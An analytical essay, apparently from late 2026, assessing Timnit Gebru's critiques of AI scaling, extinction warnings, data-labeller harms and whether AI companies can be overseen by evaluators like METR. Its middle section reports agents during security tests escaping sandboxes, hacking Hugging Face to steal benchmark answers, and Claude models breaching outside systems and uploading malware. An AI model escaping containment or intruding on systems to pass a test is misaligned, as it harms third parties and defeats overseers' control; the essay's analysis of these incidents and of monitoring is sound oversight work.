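| Main driver | What we would expect to see |
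|---|---|
| Profit | Companies stop enlarging models when the extra scale no longer pays, even if it still improves performance |
| Scale works | Organisations without commercial aims also build larger models when they have the money, and companies switch if a cheaper method does as well |
| Belief in superintelligence | Founders keep enlarging models even when smaller ones would earn more |
| Competition between states | Growth follows government support and security fears, and slows when relations improve |

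A stock-market crash would be a poor test of whether profit drives the growth of AI models, because true believers need investors as much as profit-seekers do, and both would have to stop. A better test would be whether a company with plenty of cash kept building larger models after they had stopped paying for themselves. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could one day be that company. Internal records would also help, especially budgets that compare the expected returns on large and small models.

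On present evidence, the strong form of the critics' claim looks wrong, because researchers found that scale worked, and OpenAI reorganised itself to pay for it, before anyone had a profitable product. A weaker form looks right, since without the expectation of profit, investors would hardly have supplied hundreds of billions of dollars, and models would have grown far more slowly. This undermines the idea that the present pace of growth is technically necessary. It also means that a government could slow that growth by making models less profitable, whatever their builders believe.

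### What a small model can show

The critics also need evidence that developers had a worthwhile alternative. Gebru's example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. In 2018 it asked the public to record themselves reading phrases in te reo Māori. About 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours of speech in ten days, and Te Hiku used the recordings to train software that transcribes the language. Nvidia, whose chips and software Te Hiku uses, reported in 2024 that the system was 92% accurate. OpenAI trained Whisper, its multilingual speech recognition model, on 680,000 hours of audio.

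Gebru told Satyanarayana that she admired Te Hiku for building its own small computing cluster instead of renting from Google or Amazon. As a computer science student, she had enjoyed asking how few resources a task required. She said companies now ask what they could do with all the data and chips in the world, and she thinks nobody can innovate that way. The efficiency gains since 2020 are evidence against that last claim. A company that pays billions for computing power has a strong reason to use it efficiently, even if it then spends the savings on a bigger model.

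Te Hiku's work shows that some valuable tasks don't require scale. Few people speak Māori, so a large company has little commercial reason to serve them well, and a community that cares about the language had to do the work itself. Te Hiku also knows where its recordings came from, so it avoids the problem of undocumented data that the 2021 paper described.

The Te Hiku example cannot show that small models could replace large ones generally. Transcribing one language is a defined task with a right answer, whereas customers use a general model for thousands of tasks that nobody listed in advance. Te Hiku also depends on the industry that Gebru criticises, since it uses chips that became powerful largely because bigger buyers wanted them. A fairer comparison would measure the accuracy and total cost of a small specialised system and a large general one on the same task. The large model might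 do better even on Māori, because its owner can add a language cheaply once the model exists. Te Hiku's community could still prefer its own system because no outside company can change its price or withdraw it.

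## Whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms

Gebru and many other critics think warnings about AI catastrophe draw attention and policy away from the damage AI already does. This distraction argument has two premises. One is that the feared capabilities are imaginary, so attention to them is wasted. The other is that attention is scarce, so concern about catastrophe displaces concern about present harms.

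The argument that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms assumes both that the danger is imaginary and that attention is scarce. If the danger is real, governments ought to give it some attention, even if other problems then get less. If attention isn't scarce, worrying about an imaginary danger may be silly, but it takes nothing from exploited workers. A critic could make the weaker claim that the danger is real but gets more attention than it deserves, but would then have to say how large the danger is.

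### What AI could do by December 2026

The 2023 pause letter referred to "powerful digital minds". The word "powerful" is now accurate, whether or not "minds" is. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. A month earlier OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that dates from 1991. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, often finish software work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

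Agents have also broken into other organisations' computers. The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face in July, which Stokel-Walker (2026) described in *What OpenAI’s rogue agent really did in the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models exploit known security flaws. The company had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking to see everything the models could do. The agent escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the benchmark's hidden answers. Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but it found no sign that anyone had altered its public models.

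Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 sessions from its own tests and found that three Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations since April (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic discloses AI testing breach days after OpenAI incident*). One model uploaded malware, which 15 systems downloaded and ran before someone removed it (Horne, 2026, *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*). In September the company disclosed a fourth case (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

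Three incidents in 141,006 sessions is about one in 47,000. If every session carried the same risk, a company that ran another 47,000 would have a 63% chance of at least one more break-in. The sessions surely differed, so this is only a rough estimate, but it shows why rare failures matter to companies that test on this scale.

### Understanding, capability and blame

Gebru does not accept that any of this vindicates the letter. The events of 2026 bear very differently on her claims about understanding, capability and blame.

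Her claim about understanding is the original "stochastic parrot" thesis, which she still defends. In a 2022 interview with The Markup, she said that people who hear a parrot speak coherent sentences may be impressed, but the bird is only repeating things. She told The Paper (澎湃新闻) in October 2026 that even when a chatbot's statement happens to be true, people can't count on it, because the underlying model still works in the same way.

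She is right that a model still produces text piece by piece, by choosing from a list of probabilities, but those probabilities no longer come only from patterns in human writing. If most of the text a model learns from contains a common mistake, the model might give the mistaken answer a probability of 0.6 and the right answer 0.4. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, might then raise the right answer to 0.9, so the model would usually give it even though people more often write the wrong one. And no model could have copied a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had one. Alpöge guided the approach, though by his own account Claude far outpaced him near the end.

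This doesn't settle whether a model understands anything, because a proof can be valid even if its author didn't understand it, and philosophers disagree about what understanding requires. The 2021 thesis remains defensible as a view about understanding, but it is a poor basis for predicting what models will be able to do.

Lean also helps explain how a model can be strong at mathematics and still invent facts. When a model writes a proof in Lean, the computer rejects each invalid step, so the model can fail many times and still end with a correct result. Intelligence reports have no such checker, which is how an AI-written report about an ordinary merchant ship could bring American forces close to boarding it. 澎湃新闻 raised this case with Gebru. Her warning against relying on unchecked output still holds because it is about reliability, and someone who thinks models do understand could give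 the same warning.

The claim that the feared capabilities are imaginary has held up worst. Gebru told Duran that she keeps having to assure journalists that "magical machine gods don't exist". When they ask how she knows, she says she shouldn't be the one who has to answer. That reply is fair when the claim is about godlike machines. She also told 澎湃新闻 that when researchers leave AI companies and warn that models are improving themselves, she gives their word no weight until they publish papers, data and code for others to check. This is a reasonable standard for claims about secret models, but it doesn't justify dismissing an attack that the victim also documented, or a proof that outsiders have checked.

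Her advice to The Markup is more useful here: "If there are certain capabilities that these models possess, let's describe them." She objected to calling the models intelligent because human-like language lets companies shed responsibility for building safe systems. The July attack can be described without such language, and it is worrying even if the agent has no mind. The agent combined several vulnerabilities and kept going until it was inside a live system. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the agent had not invented a wholly new kind of hacking, but that this combination and persistence stood out. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) similarly treated the attack as a sign that models were getting better at complex operations, particularly without their safeguards.

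Gebru's strongest argument is about blame. "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" she asked in a WIRED interview in September. She said that when a bridge falls down, people ask who built it to be so flimsy, not whether it was ethical or sentient. Moskovitz (2026) quoted the passage on Mastodon.

Several of the experts Stokel-Walker interviewed agreed with much of this. Woodward said the agent had "not gone rogue", since OpenAI had given it a task and it had cheated. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought OpenAI had not isolated or monitored the test particularly well. He was surprised that the company had only now started monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions, which he thought should be standard. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, said OpenAI should probably have found a way to disconnect the test environment from the outside world.

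Anthropic's incidents fit the bridge comparison even better. Someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the public internet, so Claude didn't need to break out. OpenAI's agent did, and Horne reported that it escaped through a zero-day, a security flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. Better isolation might have stopped both companies' models.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI had intended, even if the model had no malicious goals. He said that hacking another company was definitely not an acceptable way to finish the task. Unlike a bridge, an agent can try one route after another, so a barrier that would prevent an accident may not hold it. A closer comparison is a tiger that escapes from a zoo. Nobody blames the tiger, but the keepers need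 to know how high it can jump before they build the next fence.

The distinction also matters outside security tests. Gebru worries that when a chatbot says something dangerous to a child, the company behind it will blame the chatbot. She is right to reject that excuse, but she sometimes treats its weakness as a reason to doubt that the systems are powerful, which doesn't follow. Saxe said OpenAI's way of testing was "totally normal" and that the industry had worked like this for years. The models, however, had become strong enough for a failed test to damage real systems.

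### From hacking to extinction

Someone can accept all of this and still think extinction is far-fetched. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a critical study of two works that predict disaster, El Louadi (2025) traced their case to three steps: an intelligence explosion, then superintelligence, then lethal misalignment. METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is relevant to the first step, though faster research is not yet an intelligence explosion. Nobody has yet built superintelligence. The escapes are relevant to the third step because the agents did things their developers did not want, but the known damage was limited and people repaired it.

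The July attack does, however, resemble an old thought experiment. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) retells a scenario attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. The machine acts without malice, taking the resources because they would help with almost any goal, an idea that philosophers call instrumental convergence. When AI did help to prove the hypothesis, nothing like this happened. But the agent in the July attack, which had the more modest goal of passing a security test, broke into another company to get the answers. The break-in was on a far smaller scale than the takeover Minsky imagined, but the agent's behaviour followed the same pattern.

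*Big bang, low bar* (2024) responds to a 2023 editorial in Nature that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and discuss "actual risks" instead. The title refers to the principle that the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it needs to be before people should prepare for it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to eight million deaths on average, not counting future generations.

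Nobody knows the right figure. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in 2026 that 10% did not seem unreasonable, as Samrat X and Sharma reported, but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Many other imaginable disasters would also meet a low threshold, so it can't by itself determine how much a government should spend on AI. Still, a documented attack meets the threshold much more easily than a thought experiment does. The first premise of the distraction argument was defensible in March 2023, but as a general claim about capability it is now false. The evidence neither establishes nor rules out the forecast of a permanent loss of control.

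### Testing for displacement on readers

The second premise is that attention to one problem leaves less for others. In a 2023 essay in Noema, four researchers argued that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a warning of extinction can draw the attention of a whole society. That is plausible, but the attention need not come from other problems with AI. People might worry more about AI in general and less about, say, inflation.

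In economists' terms, the two concerns could be substitutes, like tea and coffee, where more of one tends to mean less of the other, or complements, like printers and ink, which people tend to want together. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* (2025) argues that worries about AI are mostly complements. If so, a person who reads that AI might escape human control may also become more willing to believe that it discriminates or spreads lies.

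The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

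Participants in the three treatment groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about existential risks, another about immediate harms and the third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

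The table gives the effect of reading about existential risks, in points on each rating scale.

| Rating | February or May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42, just short of significant after correction | +0.11, not significant |
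| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 had been false, the usual 5% threshold would still have produced about three or four false positives, so they adjusted their results to account for this.

Most of the results in the table are evidence against displacement. People who read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing it, but they did not worry less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In every group in the June study, participants rated AI as more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Hoes, who was herself skeptical of the doomsday story, announced the result on social media by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom".

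The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which suggested distraction and was almost statistically significant after the correction, but the larger June study did not replicate it. The reported figures for June imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way, so they are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of May and June gives a fall of around 0.15 on a ten-point scale. There may therefore be a small effect, but it is probably too small to explain why a society neglects exploited workers.

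The increase in perceived capability gives some support to a different complaint by Gebru, who told 澎湃新闻 that the story of a "machine god" had deceived people into thinking they could use these systems in high-risk settings. If headlines about extinction make AI seem more powerful, a general or a hospital manager might trust it too much. But participants rated AI's power to do harm, and believing that a product is dangerous does not usually make people want to buy it. To test her claim, an experiment would have to measure trust in AI's answers.

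### What a survey cannot show

Participants using a rating scale can give both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a legislature can't spend the same morning on both. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants in the first two studies to rank harms, which does force a choice, but they base their conclusion about distraction on the ratings. Their participants read five headlines on one occasion. Years of coverage, or a call from a chief executive to a minister, might have a different effect.

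The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise treats the experiments as evidence that such warnings do not distract individuals from present harms, but considers the question open for institutions, funding and regulators. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

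There is much less evidence about institutions. The broadest attempt to collect some is *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, a late-2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author works in AI governance, feels closer to the people who worry about extinction, and calls each line of evidence weak.

The effect on funding is the easiest to check. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded to fight bias in AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, it gave the league $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. The critics did not lose their funding, but the AI boom was drawing money to the study of AI in general, and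 they might have received more if worries about extinction had not competed with theirs.

The author also analyzed Google searches with a statistical model meant to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. Rising interest in existential risk was associated with more searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League and fewer for copyright. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that no hidden cause influenced two kinds of search at once, which is hard to believe for such an eventful year, and the author accepts that it is wrong.

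In October 2023 Buolamwini warned that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Policy over the next few weeks gave her warning mixed support. At the end of October President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models, and she called it "quite comprehensive". The British government's AI Safety Summit, held days later, fits her warning better. Three of its four discussions of risk were about subjects related to catastrophe, and only one was about democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers had said that other international and national processes were better suited to present harms.

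*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that members of the House of Lords thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and said that such fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. President Trump revoked all of Biden's order in January 2025, including the parts on civil rights and the parts on powerful models, which suggests that the two kinds of protection can be kept or lost together.

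Critics often add that talk of extinction suits the AI companies, but the distraction argument can suit them too. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said it was important that speculative predictions did not crowd out "proximate challenges". Meta did not want limits on powerful models. The distraction argument and the warnings of catastrophe could each be right, whatever Clegg's and Amodei's motives.

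The warnings may also have held too little attention to displace anything. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation. They attributed this to people's reluctance to think about death, their difficulty in imagining exponential growth, and the lack of any link to their own lives. Concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. The study came before AI executives and their staff began calling for a slowdown in 2026, so displacement could be stronger now. A better test would measure hearing time, enforcement staff and press coverage before and after September 2026, and compare countries where the warnings dominated the news with those where they did not.

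### The people who filter the text

Gebru and her coauthors wanted a say for workers traumatised by filtering AI outputs. Time magazine's Billy Perrigo documented a closely related case in January 2023. In late 2021 OpenAI had signed contracts worth about $200,000 with Sama, an outsourcing company with workers in Kenya, to label examples for a filter that could recognise violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. A few dozen people read passages, some describing child abuse, murder and torture in detail, and marked what each contained.

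OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, and the labellers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Three of them said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, though Sama put the figure at 70. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had mentally scarred them, and one described recurring visions after reading about a man abusing an animal in front of a child. Sama offered counselling, but the workers found the sessions rare and unhelpful. Sama ended the contracts in February 2022, eight months early.

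In 2024 the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi assessed a similar group, 144 people who had moderated Facebook content for Sama and were suing it and Meta. He diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder, and 81% of cases were severe or worse. The assessments were part of the lawsuit, which the moderators had chosen to join, so the figure can't show how common the disorder is among all such workers. The moderators also looked at images and videos, whereas OpenAI's labellers read text.

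Fear of superintelligence probably doesn't explain why these workers were neglected. OpenAI and Sama made their arrangement more than a year before the pause letter, when few politicians were discussing extinction. Facebook had agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to American moderators with similar complaints, so the industry already knew about the danger. Outsourcing explains more of the neglect, because the workers were poor, far from OpenAI's customers, and employed by another firm.

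A pause could also have left these workers worse off if it did not address pay, counselling or limits on exposure. OpenAI wanted the labels to make its models safer. The 2023 letter called on laboratories to stop training larger models and work on the safety of existing ones. That work might have required more of this labelling.

### Present harms as a route to catastrophe

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his worries differed from Gebru's because hers were not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh argues that this division is too sharp. The usual view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, is that an existential catastrophe would be an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. She contrasts this with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

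She borrows from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A small disturbance, perhaps a fault in one model, spreads through the links between systems, as when other software relies on the faulty output. Feedback makes the disturbance larger until, past some threshold, the whole system changes abruptly.

A simple calculation, which isn't Kasirzadeh's, illustrates the idea. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 100. Each year AI-related harms reduce that capacity by 8 and repairs restore 5, for a net loss of 3. After 20 years the capacity is 40, and a financial crisis of size 50, which the society would have survived at the start, overwhelms it. If repairs had restored at least 8 each year, the capacity would not have fallen.

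Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. In it, fake material has made public argument nearly impossible, criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. She bases each of these on harms that researchers already study as ethics. On this account, work on misinformation or surveillance is also work on existential risk.

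The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh does not estimate how probable it is or where the thresholds lie. As Jedlička objected, it also gives little weight to the strikes, elections and laws that might repair the damage. It is useful mainly for showing that someone can worry about present harms and catastrophe for the same reasons.

The accumulative hypothesis shouldn't be the only reason to address present harms, though. The labellers' trauma matters even though it probably won't bring down a civilisation. If funders supported only work on harms that might lead to collapse, the hypothesis would also distract from present harms.

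### What survives without the first premise

Several of the critics' conclusions do not depend on AI being weak. A company that pays people $2 an hour to read descriptions of torture owes them better treatment, however capable its model is. Companies also owe better treatment to artists whose work they took without permission. The harm is greater if a model can do an artist's job, because the artist may lose income as well as the work that was taken.

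The argument about blame becomes stronger, because careless testing matters more when a model can break into another company's systems. So does the demand for evidence of safety before release, which should now also cover testing inside the laboratory, since the models that entered other organisations' systems did so during tests.

The critics can also keep their warning about unreliable output, as long as they don't infer from it that AI systems can't be dangerous.

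The critics have to give up their advice to set catastrophe aside. In 2023 it was reasonable to tell a legislator that the feared systems did not exist and that time spent on them was wasted. By December 2026 a legislator would need some other reason to ignore them. Scarce attention could still be one, but the critics would need evidence about legislatures, regulators and newsrooms that they have not yet produced.

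## Whether AI companies can regulate themselves

Gebru does not believe that AI executives who ask for safety rules want to be restrained. "What is actually happening is regulatory capture," she told Democracy Now! in October 2026. Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules that should restrain it, to its own advantage. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its best-known form in 1971. He argued, for example, that the influence of competing railways partly explained the weight limits American states put on lorries in the early 1930s.

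In AI, regulatory capture could work in three ways. Leading companies could persuade legislators to require only what the companies already do. The cost of complying could fall mostly on their rivals. And the people who check the companies could depend on them for money, access or future jobs.

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller rival's revenue. Suppose testing and audits cost every developer $50 million a year. That would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its latest rate, but half the revenue of a company that brings in $100 million. Amodei's proposals are for frontier companies and would spare most start-ups, so they would probably hurt firms that are just reaching the frontier the most.

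| | Signs of capture | Signs of real restraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Content of the rules** | They match what the leading companies already do | They force the leaders to change too |
| **Cost** | It falls mainly on smaller or newer rivals | It rises with a developer's size and the danger of its models |
| **Overseers** | The company chooses them, can remove them and controls what they publish | The company can do none of these things |
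| **Stronger proposals from others** | The leaders try to weaken or replace them | The leaders accept them |

A company with good safety practices would probably recommend them to everyone, whether or not it wanted to hurt its rivals. Its recommendations therefore reveal less than whether it can remove its overseers and how it treats rules written by others.

### Karpf on embedded evaluators

Amodei compared the outside evaluators he wants inside AI companies to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology at George Washington University, thinks the comparison fails because supervisors are in the banks only because the government requires it, while Anthropic invited its evaluators in. He adds that banks cooperate partly because they fear enormous fines.

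He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and its competitors were offering top engineers far more. If evaluators earn similar salaries, he expects the money to come from people with a stake in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees doing similar work beside them, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs at the company. Evaluation would therefore become a "revolving door to the industry," or the evaluators would be outmatched by the people they were checking. He expects the arrangement to resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts Andersen approved until it collapsed in 2001.

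METR, the evaluator Amodei named, seems well aware of the salary problem. Its founder explained in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with frontier laboratories to hire the people it needs. METR has also become much richer, with about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. That was roughly $2 million for each of its approximately 35 employees, though the money has to cover much more than salaries. METR can probably match the entry-level pay that Karpf mentions, but not the offers to star engineers.

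The Enron comparison is also inexact. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, about half of it for consulting, and could have lost that income by objecting to the accounts. METR takes no fees from the companies it evaluates, but it depends on them for access and cannot carry out its evaluations without it.

Karpf's argument about enforcement is stronger. After Enron, Congress created a public board to oversee auditors and stopped them from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audited. If an audit firm wanted to keep a client, its staff also had to wait a year before taking a top finance job there. These rules addressed both consulting fees and staff moving to clients, and accountants had not imposed them on themselves.

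Legal power is not enough, though. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors, who had the authority to act but used it too slowly. Companies can also hire public officials. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee chair Chi Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest".

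### The dispute over METR's independence

Gebru's doubts about METR focus more than Karpf's on the people involved. She told 澎湃新闻 that METR gets funding from effective altruists, including Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first major investment round. She said that people at METR and the companies live together, socialize and even marry one another. She would prefer that experienced cybersecurity specialists test the companies' security, and she did not consider METR's work on runaway models a real audit.

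*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) described the connections in more detail. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

The financial connection is less direct. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, supported the organisation that METR later split from. Coefficient's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR also received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspected that Coefficient had expected the money to reach METR but admitted having no proof.

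METR says on its website that it is funded by donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. However, it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units in which companies sell access to their models. Gyges considers these a form of payment, since they are worth millions of dollars.

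METR's list of supporters partly confirms what Gebru said about Tallinn. It includes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of his money. But Tallinn also co-founded FLI and signed its 2023 pause letter, which someone trying to protect Anthropic from a slowdown would be unlikely to do. His support is better evidence that METR and Anthropic agree about what is dangerous than that METR wants Anthropic to make money.

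That shared idea may be the more serious limitation from the critics' point of view. METR studies AI agents to find out whether their developers are "on track to lose control of them". An evaluator with that purpose could be honest and have no financial ties to a company, yet never ask what the company pays its data labellers or whether artists agreed to the use of their work. The companies would also need evaluators who examine questions like these.

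Anthropic's choice of evaluators can be judged by its own standard. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR falls a little short of this because it receives free tokens, which it could fix by paying for them. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic also named as an evaluator, is a harder case because the two companies have had a commercial partnership since December 2025 to bring Claude to large businesses.

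METR has described its role more modestly than the people who cite it. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". On that point it agreed with Gebru. Yet when Anthropic announced METR's new access, the company also cited its own pledge at the White House to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". A company could satisfy such a pledge by working with a group that does not consider itself an auditor.

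### What METR published and what Anthropic withheld

METR has embarrassed Anthropic several times, which a captured evaluator would be reluctant to do. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but wrote that the company's evidence did not adequately support it. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no".

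In November they disagreed about the size of the speed-up from AI. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

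A threshold can make even a trivial difference in measurement important, such as the difference between 1.97 and 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had in mid-July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Five days after the review was published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on the future models it expected, not on what it had observed so far.

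This is evidence against simple capture, though weaker than it looks. Amodei had been telling the public since September that AI was speeding up AI research, so METR was supporting his main argument. A company about to sell shares may also not object to being told that it is improving faster than it admitted. METR's criticism in May and its attacks on the monitoring systems are better signs of independence, because neither gave Anthropic an obvious commercial advantage.

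The size of the assessment supports the charge that METR is outmatched. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews. That is about half a year's work for one person, to assess a company with thousands of employees. METR's estimate was correspondingly uncertain. It estimated that the speed had doubled, but would not have been surprised if the true speed-up had been 1.3 or 3 times. In October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff had equipment and workspace at Anthropic.

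Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it could publish its broad conclusions about risk. Disclosing the redactions keeps readers from thinking the assessment is complete, but they still can't check the reasoning.

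A committee of British MPs tried to check METR's report on AI research and development at Anthropic. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked the company for the full version on 27 November. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She said the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and called this "a trade-off". Byrne replied the same day, in a letter of the same title (Byrne, 2026), that her reasoning added to concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

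Byrne's second request is a good test of the company's explanation. Publishing the evidence could well help rivals, but showing it privately to a committee should not, unless somebody leaks it. A bank could not give its supervisor the answer that White gave Byrne. This difference illustrates Karpf's point about compulsion, and METR's honesty does not solve that problem.

### The White House accord

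Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company has now agreed to do.

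By 31 December 2026:

- form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models
- hire an external auditor
- announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls

By 31 January 2027:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place
- aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. A company can also meet every deadline without changing much. It has to hire an auditor by the end of December, but Stan notes that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The standards due in January are internal, so two companies could adopt quite different rules and both comply. In the race game, a promise with no penalty leaves racing as attractive as before, apart from any damage to a company's reputation.

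AI companies that break their public promises may face one indirect sanction. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken promise as deception, and it has done so when companies broke promises about privacy. It is unclear whether it would do this to companies that the White House regards as partners. Karpf cites the commission's former chair, Lina Khan, who thinks it could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

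Gebru told 澎湃新闻 that the signing was "more like a performance". She argued that executives who say their models are too powerful to control are really telling the government to keep such models from their rivals and not to obstruct their own companies with regulation. She objected that the United States already had ways to hold companies responsible, and that Trump had given these companies the privilege of regulating themselves.

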